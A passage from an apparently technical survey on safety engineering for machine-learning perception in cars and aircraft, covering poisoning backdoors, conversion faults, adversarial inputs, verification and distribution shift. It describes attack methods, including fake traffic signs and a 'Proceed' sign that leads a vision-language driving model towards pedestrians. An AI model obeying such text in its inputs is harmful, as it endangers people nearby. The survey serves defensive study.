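Neither proof shows that someone who can only poison data could plant such a backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on attackers who rely on the labels of poisoned examples. If training can learn the trigger rule from those labels, a defender with the weights and the same number of labelled examples can learn it too. This result could help investigators after an incident, when they have recordings of triggered inputs. It does not help developers discover that a backdoor exists, and they seldom have triggered examples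 before an accident.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss remedies that do not depend on detecting a backdoor. A client could verify the whole training run, including the source of the random numbers. Adding noise to each input can also disable a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker alters inputs. More training may not help, because the backdoor based on signatures can survive it.

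### Are such attacks realistic in certified industries?

Certified industries use vetted suppliers and controlled data, and an attacker would need access to the training process and later to the scene where the system operates. Carlini and Terzis note that curated datasets are harder to poison. *BadDet+* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that triggers drawn on digital images often fail in the physical world. Souly and colleagues did not demonstrate a complete attack on a commercial model.

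These are good reasons to consider poisoning unlikely in some projects, but the aerospace industry does not consider its existing rules sufficient. In the Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024), a committee led by staff of GE Aerospace and Boeing wrote that current guidance "does not provide any protection against data poisoning". Existing standards may secure the software on the aircraft, but the committee also saw risks in the training data and the environment where developers build the model. It urged the groups writing the new aviation standard to cover deliberate attacks in the first edition.

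Physical triggers are also becoming easier to use. *BadDet+* describes attacks triggered by a particular T-shirt or a basketball, and others that became more effective when the poisoned data included photographs of real triggers. For a system with a closed dataset and a model trained from scratch, it seems reasonable to concentrate on insiders and software packages. If outside firms supply labels or weights, tampering should stay on the list of threats unless someone can show how the project would detect it.

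### Integrity, provenance and auditability

Integrity means that nobody has changed the data, weights or software without authorisation. To check this, developers can compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of a file does, when they approve an item and again before they use it. Matching hashes show that the item is the one they approved, but not that it was clean when they approved it, so developers have to protect the integrity of data from the point where they originate.

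Pre-trained models and software packages need a record of their provenance so that they are traceable, as data must be. For a bought model, the record should cover the data and process used to produce it. If the supplier will not disclose these, testing cannot make up for the missing information. A highly critical function may then need a different supplier or an independent safeguard, such as a radar system that can brake the car without the camera.

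Auditability allows an independent party to check these claims. In the strongest check, the developer trains a model using random numbers that the auditor supplies, and the auditor repeats the training with the same numbers and the recorded data and software, then compares the two models. Small differences in arithmetic between computers can prevent an exact match, so the developer also has to record the hardware and software versions. If the auditor accepts an approximate match instead, an attacker may be able to hide a change within the tolerance.

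## Faults from training, development tools and integration

A team with sound, untampered data can still build a dangerous system. The team may train the model towards the wrong goal, change the model's behaviour when moving it to the vehicle's computer, or connect it to people and equipment that rely on it too much.

### Model type, loss and performance measure

An unsuitable type of model limits what training can achieve. For example, a detector that receives one image at a time cannot measure how fast a person is walking towards the road. A model that is too simple makes many mistakes even on its training data, while one that is too flexible does well on the training data but much worse on the test data. Developers can check for both problems by also training a simpler model and a more complex one on the same data.

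The loss function determines which mistakes training reduces most. Suppose a missed pedestrian does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, and the detector estimates a probability p that a region contains a person. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 100p when the detector doesn't report a person and 1 − p when it does. The detector should report a person whenever p exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. If its developers treat both mistakes as equally bad, it will report a person only when p exceeds 50%. The overall error rate may still be low, so developers need to count misses and false alarms separately.

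A poor performance measure can hide such faults. Suppose two detectors each miss a person in 30 of the 300 frames in a ten-second video, so both score 90%. One misses the person in every tenth frame, and tracking software can easily fill these gaps. The other misses the person for 30 frames in a row, which is one second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in that time.

Required performance can also differ between conditions. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) proposes separate targets for each condition. In its example, a model must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles by day, and 85% of each at night.

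### Variation between training runs

Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Two runs with the same data and settings therefore produce different models if their random number generators start from different seeds.

Models trained with different random seeds can have almost the same accuracy but differ widely in how robust they can be proved to be. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, changing only the seed. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Le and Cao then measured the share of test images for which software could prove that no alteration below a set size would change the network's answer. This share averaged 54.3% across the networks, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

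Part of that spread comes from the chosen size of alteration, because the share of provable images falls steeply near that size. On images of frost on Mars, the standard deviation was at most 11.8 points, which is still large.

Developers might train many models and keep the most robust one. This would probably work on the digits, since networks that did well on half of the images also did well on the other half. But on the Mars images, the correlation between scores on the two halves was as low as 0.31, so much of the chosen model's high score might be due to luck.

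Accuracy can also vary between training runs. For the language model in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), this variation was about twice that due to the choice of test questions. To show that one training method is better than another, developers should therefore repeat each with several seeds. They should also verify the particular model they will install, and again after every retraining.

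### Repeated use of the test set

Choosing the model with the best test score from many candidates favours models that did well on that test by chance. Suppose 30 models each have a true error rate of 1%, and their mistakes on 10,000 test images are independent. The best of them will typically have a measured error rate of about 0.8%.

In practice the effect can be smaller, because models make many of the same mistakes. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five image and text tasks. In each run they chose the best of 30 random hyperparameter settings, using either the validation or the test data. Choosing on the test data raised average test accuracy by about 0.1 to 2.8 percentage points, depending on the model and task. In 35 of 40 cases this was less than the normal variation between runs, and the ranking of the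 models hardly changed.

That is reassuring for researchers who only want to know which model is better. But a safety requirement concerns the error rate itself, and if the limit is 1%, an estimate that is off by 0.1 percentage points is off by a tenth of the limit. The experiment also used random settings, and developers who study each test result before deciding what to try next could overfit more.

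Keeping the test data secret does not fully prevent overfitting to it, because every reported score reveals a little about the data. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives the example of the ARC Prize, an AI competition whose organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. A safety team can log every use of its test set and keep a second set for a single final test. A clearly lower score on the second set suggests overfitting to the first, provided that both sets come from the same conditions.

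### Reduced numerical precision

Developers usually train a network with 32-bit numbers, then often convert it to 8-bit integers (INT8) to save memory and time. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, an 8-bit version can store them only in steps of about 0.008, so a weight of 0.0317 becomes 0.0315. These rounding errors pass through every layer and can change the predicted class when two classes have nearly equal scores.

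*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) compared the decisions of converted models with those of the originals on 7,854 images. All the conversions that strictly kept 32-bit precision reproduced every decision. The table shows some of the INT8 results.

| Model and conversion tool | Decisions changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, LiteRT | 2.42% | −0.42 |
| ResNet-50, ONNX Runtime | 4.07% | −0.15 |
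| DeiT tiny, LiteRT | 3.65% | −0.06 |
| EfficientNet B0, ExecuTorch | 16.97% | −9.33 |
| EfficientNet B0, TensorRT | 98.13% | −84.25 |

An ordinary accuracy test would show that the last two conversions were broken, but it would not detect the changes in the first three. In the ONNX Runtime version of ResNet-50, for example, the conversion corrected 102 mistakes and introduced 114 new ones, which nearly cancelled out.

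Rane looked for such changes by comparing the model's decisions before and after conversion on the 200 images where the original model came closest to a tie. This check caught all 40 versions of the image models that changed at least 0.5% of decisions, and raised no false alarms on the exact conversions. It does not show whether a changed decision matters for safety, so engineers still have to examine the changes.

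Conversion can also reduce accuracy more in unusual conditions than in ordinary ones. *Recti-Q* (2026) found that 4-bit conversion hardly affected accuracy on ordinary test images but lowered one model's accuracy on sketches by 4 percentage points. Developers should therefore repeat their tests for rare conditions on the converted model.

The same INT8 model can behave differently on different processors. *Is INT8 Portable?* (Shin, 2026) reports that two processors gave the same answer on all 1,000 test images when they used the same integer arithmetic routines, but on only 958 to 965 when they did not. One chip did not use the scaling factors supplied with the model, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5% without any error message. Tests on a developer's workstation therefore cannot replace tests on the computer that will run the model in the final system.

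### Library faults, timing and damaged weights

Software libraries can cause wrong outputs through accidental bugs as well as tampering. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a compiler that speeds up neural networks. Of 296 high-priority problems reported for the PyTorch library in a year, 57 concerned compiled models that gave wrong outputs without a crash or warning. The most common bugs occurred when a program overwrote data and the compiler failed to track which variables shared memory. Five existing testing tools together found only 33.8% of the bugs in a benchmark, and a new tool found 23 previously unknown bugs. Developers can check for such bugs by comparing the outputs of the compiled and uncompiled models, including on extreme inputs, but this won't reveal a fault that affects both.

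A correct output can also arrive too late. Storing a model's numbers in fewer bits doesn't always make it faster. In Shin's tests, using 8-bit integers (INT8) doubled the speed of ResNet-50 on one processor but made it 1.8 times slower on another, which lacked a suitable instruction. On one accelerator chip, a detector took 26 times as long as a classifier, mainly because the chip had to send out far more data. Engineers should time the whole process on the final computer, with crowded scenes and other programs running, and compare the slowest result with the deadline. Measurements alone may miss the worst case. Delseny and colleagues note that, for conventional software on complex processors, engineers also analyse the hardware and the program.

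Radiation or a failing memory cell can flip a bit in a stored weight. As *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) explains, the effect depends on which bit changes. In its 8-bit example, the computer stores the weight 0.0315 as the integer 4. Flipping the lowest bit gives 5, or 0.039, which hardly matters, but flipping the highest gives −124, or −0.98. In a 32-bit weight, one flipped bit can turn 0.0317 into about 10³⁷.

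A flipped bit in the weights may suddenly change the outputs for ordinary images, until the computer reloads the weights. Error-correcting memory can repair many flips. The computer can also periodically recalculate a checksum of the weights and run the model on a stored image with a known correct output. The checksum detects a flipped bit even if the flip doesn't change the output for that image. Running the stored image can also reveal a faulty processor.

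### AI tools in development

Developers increasingly use AI to label images and write code. A labelling model can make systematic errors, as human annotators do, and tests will miss them if the same model labels the test data. People can check the model by labelling a sample without seeing its suggestions.

Generated code is easier to check because engineers can review and test it like any other code. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) describes an AI-written program for drawing part of an aircraft wing. The program had to pass 23 fixed checks before engineers could use it, and it passed all of them on the first attempt. Tan points out that a check can be correct and still fail to capture the original requirement, so someone also has to review the checks.

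In aviation, a tool may need qualification, a formal process for showing that engineers can rely on it. According to Tan, the required level depends on how the tool could affect the software and how critical that software is. In a September 2026 paper on its approach to AI, EASA said that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

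By this standard, checking 1,000 of a million automatic labels would not be enough to avoid qualification. Checking all of them would be enough, but would remove much of the tool's benefit. Using a second AI model to check the labels is also doubtful. Tan cites a 2025 study of more than 350 language models, in which Kim and colleagues found that the models' errors were substantially correlated, even between large models from different companies.

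### Overconfidence and overreliance

Many models attach a confidence score to each output. The scores are calibrated if, for example, 90% of the detections with a score of 0.9 are correct. *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026) notes that neural networks tend to be overconfident. If a camera reports an empty road with 99% confidence but such reports are right only 90% of the time, the software that combines the sensor data may wrongly disregard the radar.

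To check calibration, developers group outputs by confidence and count how many in each group are correct. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. With two classes and a constant of 2, a confidence of 99% becomes 91%. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Developers should check calibration again after converting the model, since rounding can alter the scores.

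People can also trust a system too much. Tan cites a review showing that both experts and beginners overlook errors made by automation, and that training alone does not prevent this. Explanations may not help either, since in another study Tan cites, they made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

If a safety analysis assumes that operators catch 99% of wrong outputs but they catch only half, fifty times as many errors get through as the analysis predicts. A low rate of overrides may be a sign that operators trust the system too much, but it could also mean that the system is seldom wrong. A better check is to insert known errors in a simulator and count how many of them the operators notice. Operators can also trust a system too little, as when hospital staff learn to ignore frequent alerts.

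### Redundant models that fail together

Engineers often protect a critical function with two channels, so that one can act if the other fails. Suppose each channel fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures have a shared cause that disables both. With p as the failure rate of one channel and β as the shared fraction,

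P(both fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081 ≈ 0.0001

The channels now fail together about once in 10,000 demands, 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Nearly all of these joint failures come from the shared cause, so reducing the channels' independent failures hardly lowers the joint rate. Even if only one channel failure in 1,000 has a shared cause, the channels still fail together about twice as often as they would if all their failures were independent.

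Two learned models can easily share such causes, for example the same training images, labelling instructions, pre-trained weights or camera. In Rane's experiment, two conversion tools each changed about 2.4% of ResNet-50's decisions. If the changes had been independent, both tools would have changed the decision on about 5 images, but they did so on about 150. A changed decision is not necessarily a mistake, but the overlap shows how poor the assumption of independence can be.

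Running the same model on two different processors protects against some hardware faults, but not against anything the model has failed to learn. Shin's results also suggest that the two processors may disagree on about 4% of images when neither is faulty, so a system that shuts down at every disagreement would stop far too often.

Engineers of conventional software can seek independence by having separate teams write different programs. Delseny and colleagues consider such dissimilarity harder to achieve with ML. Different network designs trained on the same incomplete data may all miss the same people. A radar channel that uses no learned model is likely to share fewer causes of failure with the camera, though heavy rain could still affect both.

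### The required properties

Repeatability means developers can retrain the model and get the same result within a stated tolerance. Kuwajima and colleagues recommend recording the model structure, training data, settings, initial weights and random seeds. Performance should also stay acceptable when only the seed changes, because a method that works with just one seed may fail at the next retraining.

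A faithful implementation keeps the properties that the original model had in its tests. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, turn this into an error budget. If f is the true value, f₁ the original model's output and f₂ the converted model's output, then

|f − f₂| ≤ |f − f₁| + |f₁ − f₂|

If the permitted error is 1.0 and the original model is never wrong by more than 0.55, conversion may add an error of at most about 0.45. Valot and colleagues calculate this limit for each performance measure and apply the strictest. For a model that estimates a helicopter's weight, the strictest limit was 0.008. A 32-bit version on an embedded computer differed from the original by less than 0.000001, and a 14-bit integer version by 0.002. A 12-bit version differed by 0.02 and failed. They measured these differences on test inputs, so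 larger differences could occur on other inputs.

Confidence scores are calibrated when they match how often the final system's outputs are observed to be correct. This has to hold separately for important conditions such as night and rain, because overconfidence in one can cancel out underconfidence in another in the overall figures.

Independence means that the joint failure rate of redundant channels is low enough for the safety argument. Developers can measure this rate by running both channels on the same scenes and counting joint failures. In the example above, 100,000 independent scenes would produce about 10 joint failures with the shared cause, but most likely none without it. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million scenes without a joint failure. When the required rate is very low, developers therefore also need to identify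 the shared causes and remove them from the design.

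## Adversarial inputs

Outsiders who cannot touch a model's training data can still attack it through its inputs once it is in use. An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered so that the model gives a wrong output. The usual formal definition also requires the alteration to be small. If a model f answers correctly on an input x, then x′ is an adversarial input when

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x)

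For an image, ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel, and ε is the limit on that change. Pixel brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. The definition assumes that such a small change does not alter the correct answer.

### Why small changes are enough

Suppose a simple detector multiplies each of 1,000 pixels by a weight, adds up the results, and reports a person if the total is above zero. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. For one image the total is 0.15, so the detector reports a person. An attacker now darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by 0.02. All these changes push the total the same way, and together they lower it by

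1,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.2

The total falls to −0.05 and the detector misses the person, although no pixel has changed by more than about five brightness levels.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.02 at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically changes by √1,000 × 0.0002, or about 0.006. A team that tests only with sensor noise would conclude that this detector is very stable. The gap widens with larger images, because the attacker's effect grows with the number of pixels, while the effect of noise grows only with the square root of that number.

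Many deep networks are nearly linear over a small range of inputs, so the gradient, which gives the effect of each pixel on the loss, can take the place of a linear model's weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and limiting each pixel's total change to ε. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) tested both attacks on the computers of small self-driving vehicles. FGSM hardly slowed the computers, but PGD slowed them so much that monitoring processing time could help detect the attack.

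### What the attacker needs to know

An attacker needs the model's structure and weights to calculate a gradient, but an attacker without them can query the model repeatedly instead. In the linear example, the attacker can brighten one pixel slightly and see how much the total changes, which gives that pixel's weight. Repeating this for every pixel reveals the whole model in 1,001 queries.

Many products show only an answer, without a confidence score. An attacker can blend a picture of a person with a picture of an empty road and look for the mixture at which the answer flips. Ten queries, each halving the remaining range, locate this point to within about a thousandth of the full range. Testing small changes to this mixture shows which pixels push the answer one way or the other. Limiting the number of queries can protect a model on a remote server, but not one inside a car that the attacker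 can buy.

An attacker can also build the attack on a similar model and hope that it works on the target. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang et al., 2025) compares attacks that make a detector report a STOP sign where there is none. In simulated scenes, an older attack worked 98.6% of the time on the model it was optimised for, but less than 5% of the time on most other models. The paper's own attack averaged 82.7% across eight models. It uses an image generator to produce something like a logo or graffiti, then adjusts the picture until a detector identifies it as a STOP sign, a process that takes 27 minutes.

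### Digital and physical attacks

In a digital attack, the attacker alters the image after the camera has recorded it. This requires access to the vehicle's software or network, and an attacker with that access may have easier options. When Nguyen and colleagues overwrote the model's steering output, the vehicle deviated strongly and consistently, and the attack required almost no computation.

A physical attack alters the scene, for instance with stickers on a sign or a pattern projected onto the road. The attacker needs no access to the car, but the pattern has to work at different distances and angles, in changing light, and after a printer has altered its colours. Most physical attacks therefore make large changes to a small area instead of tiny changes everywhere. They also tend to work less well in the real world than in simulation. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026)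 describes a camouflage pattern on a 1:18 scale model car that misled three families of detectors 66% to 73% of the time, less often than in the simulator.

A physical attack may be invisible to people. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim et al., 2026) describes a near-infrared display that an attacker can switch on remotely, and reports high success rates in tests on two traffic signs and 12 models at distances of up to 20 metres. A camera filter that blocks infrared light would probably stop this attack, but it might worsen night vision.

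### Tests on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested attacks on commercial systems more broadly. The attacks succeeded every time against certain functions, but their overall success rates were much lower than the researchers had expected.

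One likely reason for the low overall rate is that commercial systems keep a sign in memory after recognising it. Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of hiding a STOP sign in each video frame, independently of the others, and the car records 20 frames as it approaches. The sign stays hidden in all 20 frames on 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of approaches. An attack that fakes a sign in 10% of frames would succeed at least once on 88% of approaches. Real frames are not independent, and a system may require several detections before it accepts a sign, but hiding a sign is still harder than faking one.

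Ma and colleagues had much more success with fake signs. They drove two production cars from leading brands past their pictures ten times in each scenario, clearing the car's memory between runs. In 97% of runs, the car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" sign that did not exist. People were harder to mislead. Of 121 who looked at the fake STOP sign, 21% thought it was real.

The experimenters recorded only what the cars displayed, so the test does not show whether either car would have braked. In a separate simulation of a complete driving system, the fake STOP sign made the car stop in all ten runs. Earlier attacks never made it stop, because the detector recognised those fakes only at short range, too late to affect the car's decision.

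Several tests from 2026 attacked models that plan a car's path, but none used production cars. *Beyond Crash* (2026) showed patches on a phone screen to a physical test vehicle, and the vehicle followed the attacker's full sequence of steering changes in both test environments. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on recorded driving data. For one planner, the patch raised the rate of dangerously short times to collision from 4.9% to 22.8%. The planned paths never left the road or went the wrong way, so a monitor that checked only for those two faults would have missed the danger.

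### Text that the model treats as an instruction

Some experimental cars and drones use a language model that also interprets camera images. Such a model may treat words in the scene as instructions. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, found that a sign with the word "Proceed" could make a driving model continue towards pedestrians on a crossing. The same word failed in different colours, so they used repeated queries to optimise the wording and appearance of their signs. The attack succeeded in up to 81.8% of cases with the driving model, up to 95.5% with a model that tracks objects from a drone, and at least 87% on a real robotic vehicle.

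Anyone can read these signs, so the threat cannot be defined by a limit on how much the input is altered. The requirement must instead specify which text has authority over the car. For example, text in view must not change the car's commands unless it is on a kind of traffic sign the car is supposed to obey. This requirement would not cover fake traffic signs, which are a separate threat.

### Adversarial training and filters

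In adversarial training, developers attack the model while they train it, and teach it the right answers for the altered inputs. Formally, they look for the parameters θ that

minimise Σ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), with the maximum over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The sum runs over the training examples, and δ is the alteration. Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers usually approximate it with PGD. The trained model resists the alterations that PGD finds, but a better attack may find others that fool it. Adversarial training can therefore make a model more robust without proving how robust it is.

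Other defences try to find and remove the attacker's pattern before the model processes the image. Ma and colleagues tested three of these on their fake signs. One kept 97% of the detections of genuine signs but let 83% of the fakes through. Another let through only 44% of the fakes, but the detector then found just 4% of genuine signs.

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a better result from changing the training method. Researchers attached two printed bars, covering about 19% of the surface, to a real speed limit sign. Four models classified the sign correctly in 12 of 16 cases with the new method, compared with 6 of 16 without it. But the attacker had not adapted the bars to the new models, and a defence often looks more effective than it is when the attacker doesn't know about it.

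### From Reluplex to current verifiers

Formal verification is the attempt to prove that no attack exists. A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the output. It returns a proof that the condition holds throughout the region, returns a counterexample, or times out. For the linear detector above, the lowest total an attacker can reach is 0.15 − 10ε, so no attack exists if ε is below 0.015.

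A typical deep network combines many such sums with units called ReLUs, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit has two cases, so the number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of units, as *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* reduced the work by splitting a unit into its two cases only when the proof required it, and could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could. *DeepSafe* (2017) calls the method sound and complete, meaning that its proofs are correct and that it will always reach an answer given enough time.

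Reluplex's developers tested it on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 units and five inputs each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. The 2026 competition used the same ten properties, in 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds each. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* uses the networks as a worked example for users of commercial software.

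Proofs about these five-input networks can cover wide ranges of input values, but an image has thousands of inputs, so verifiers usually prove properties only for a small region around each test image.

The best current verifiers calculate lower and upper bounds on the value each unit can take across the region. If the lower bound on the right class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, no input in the region can change the answer. Simple bounds are quick to calculate but often too wide. For example, if a and b both equal x, and x lies between 0 and 1, then a − b is always 0, but separate bounds on a and b would allow any value from −1 to 1. When the bounds are too wide for a proof, the verifier divides the problem into smaller cases and calculates tighter bounds for each.

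The winner of the 2026 competition solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The runner-up, which its developers created in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, solved 3,108. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but proposers had to fit their problems into strict time limits. The object detection problems use a reduced network and images of only 52 by 52 pixels. Another set concerns camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than the vibration of a car.

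Verifiers can also be wrong. In a competition between verifiers, Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect or unsupported answer from the winner and 94 from the tool in fourth place. A second verifier could catch some mistakes, but several of these tools calculate bounds with the same methods and may share faults. A safer verifier would produce a proof that a separate program could check, which the organisers hope to require one day. Developers also have to repeat the proof after they convert the model for the car's computer.

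### Certified accuracy in 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no alteration within ε changes the answer. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six state-of-the-art models trained to make such proofs easier, and the table shows four of them. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are sets of small photographs with 10 and 200 classes respectively. "Undecided" means that the verifier reached no result within 1,000 seconds.

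| Images and model | ε | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard network | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wider network | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard network | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, standard network | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The undecided images may or may not be safe from attack, so the true share of safe images is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the first model and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the second. These ranges overlap, so the results don't show which model is more robust. Testing with attacks instead of proofs gives only an upper limit on this share, because a stronger attack might succeed where the tested ones failed.

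The defense greatly reduces ordinary accuracy. With ε = 8/255, the model classifies 57% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, while conventional networks classify well over 90% correctly. In a pedestrian detector, this much loss of accuracy would endanger more people than most attackers could.

### Do these attacks matter for safety engineering?

Some safety engineers leave adversarial inputs to security specialists or ignore them. Delseny et al. and Tambon et al. both exclude cybersecurity, and the driverless train project discussed later excludes attacks. Standards have offered little help. In 2021, Tambon et al. noted that the automotive standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction set no strict criteria for adversarial examples.

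Sceptics have good evidence, including the low overall success rates of attacks against commercial systems. A wrong output from one component also need not cause an accident. The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* points out that a self-driving car that misses an obscured stop sign should still detect cross traffic and brake. Nguyen and colleagues cite work in which attacks that caused more than 70% of objects to go undetected had no effect on a complete driving system. A saboteur could also simply remove the stop sign instead of tampering with it. Fog and darkness affect every car without an attacker, so money spent on handling them may save more lives than money spent on preventing attacks.

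But a safety analysis that treats failures as random can badly underestimate an attack. If a model fails on one image in a million, an attacker can print that image on a billboard, where it affects every passing car that uses the model. Redundancy helps only if another source provides the same information, and radar cannot detect the number on a speed limit sign. Success rates also go out of date, as when Ma and colleagues reached 97% on two production cars with a new method about a year after the test that found those low rates.

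Adversarial inputs can also reveal weaknesses that matter even when nobody is attacking the system. When Ma and colleagues left the text off their fake STOP signs, only 19% of people recognised them as STOP signs, but the detection model did in 82% of cases. A model that depends so little on the text might make a car stop for an ordinary red advertisement.

Current evidence suggests that hiding an obstacle from a car with several kinds of sensor is a minor threat, while faking a traffic sign is a serious one. How serious an attack is depends largely on what the vehicle does with the false output. A false 5 km/h limit on a display is a nuisance, but a car that obeys it on a motorway could cause a rear-end collision. A team can test this without building an attack by feeding the false output into the rest of the system in simulation. If no hazard follows even when the false output persists,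 the team doesn't need to estimate how likely the attack is.

### Local robustness and the choice of distance

The property that adversarial inputs threaten is local robustness. A model is locally robust at an input x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

A locally robust model can still be wrong, for example by missing the same person in every altered version of an image. Local robustness also covers only the inputs that somebody has checked. A requirement must therefore state which inputs to check, how many of them must pass, and the distance ε.

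Researchers often choose ε by convention, such as 8/255, so that they can compare results. In a safety requirement, it should follow from the access that the threat list gives the attacker:

- Someone with stickers can change part of a sign completely but can't change the rest of the scene. The requirement should allow any change to, say, 20% of the sign's surface, and a limit on each pixel would be the wrong measure.
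- Someone with an infrared lamp can only add light. The limit depends on how much light a portable lamp delivers at the relevant distance.
- Someone who sends false positions to a collision-avoidance system can shift them as far as the system's plausibility checks allow. If these checks accept a jump of 100 metres, ε for that input has to be at least 100 metres.
- Someone who controls the link between camera and computer can replace the whole image. No model can withstand this, so the developers have to protect the link.

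Robustness requirements need separate limits for natural disturbances such as fog. The size of the input change within which a model's output must stay the same can also be too large. A sticker that changes a 30 into an 80 covers only a small part of a speed limit sign, but a model that reads the altered sign correctly will output 80. If attackers can alter signs this way, greater robustness will not help, and the car needs another source for the speed limit, such as a map.

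## Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. It can happen without an attacker or a mistake in development. For example, when winter arrives, a hospital opens a cancer ward, or a carmaker starts selling in a foggier country, the old test results no longer describe how well the model works.

### Three kinds of shift

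Let X be the input, such as an image or a patient's record, and Y the correct answer. The joint distribution P(X, Y), which describes how often each combination occurs, splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) · P(X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y)

P(Y | X) is the probability of an answer for a given input. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of shift according to which of these factors changes.

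| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, P(X) | The right answer for each input | Fog becomes more common |
| Label shift | The frequency of outcomes, P(Y) | What the inputs look like for each outcome | An epidemic doubles the number of cases, but the sick have the usual symptoms |
| Concept drift | The relation between input and outcome, P(Y given X) | The inputs, P(X) | After a new vaccine, patients arrive with the same symptoms but fewer deteriorate |

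*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) points out that the difference between covariate shift and label shift is subtle. The mix of inputs usually changes in both, but under label shift the probability of a label given an input changes too. Suppose 5% of patients have a disease, and patients with a certain pattern of symptoms have a 20% risk of it. If the disease becomes twice as common, the risk for patients with those symptoms rises to about 35%, so a model that still reports 20% underestimates it.

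A hospital can sometimes measure label shift without waiting for diagnoses. Suppose its model raises an alert for 60% of patients with the disease and 12% of those without it. At a prevalence of 5%, it raises an alert for 14.4% of all patients. If that share rises to 16.8%, the prevalence has doubled to 10%, provided that the shift is label shift. If the hospital has instead started to admit older patients, who set off more false alarms, the calculation gives the wrong answer.

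Concept drift may be the hardest kind of shift to adapt to, because it changes P(Y | X), which is what a supervised model is trained to estimate. Pure concept drift leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, so checking the inputs cannot reveal it, and someone has to compare predictions with later outcomes.

### Unfamiliar inputs and natural disturbances

A shift is a property of many inputs, but a single unfamiliar input can also cause a failure. A horse-drawn carriage may cross a car's path once in ten years, which hardly affects the distribution, but a detector trained without images of carriages may miss it. The distribution can also shift when every input is familiar, for example if the training data include fog and fog becomes more common.

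Natural disturbances, such as fog, raindrops or a dirty lens, make an input harder to interpret without changing the right answer. Unlike an attacker's alterations, they are not designed to exploit the model's weaknesses. If fog is as common in the training data as on the road, it makes the task harder but is not a distribution shift.

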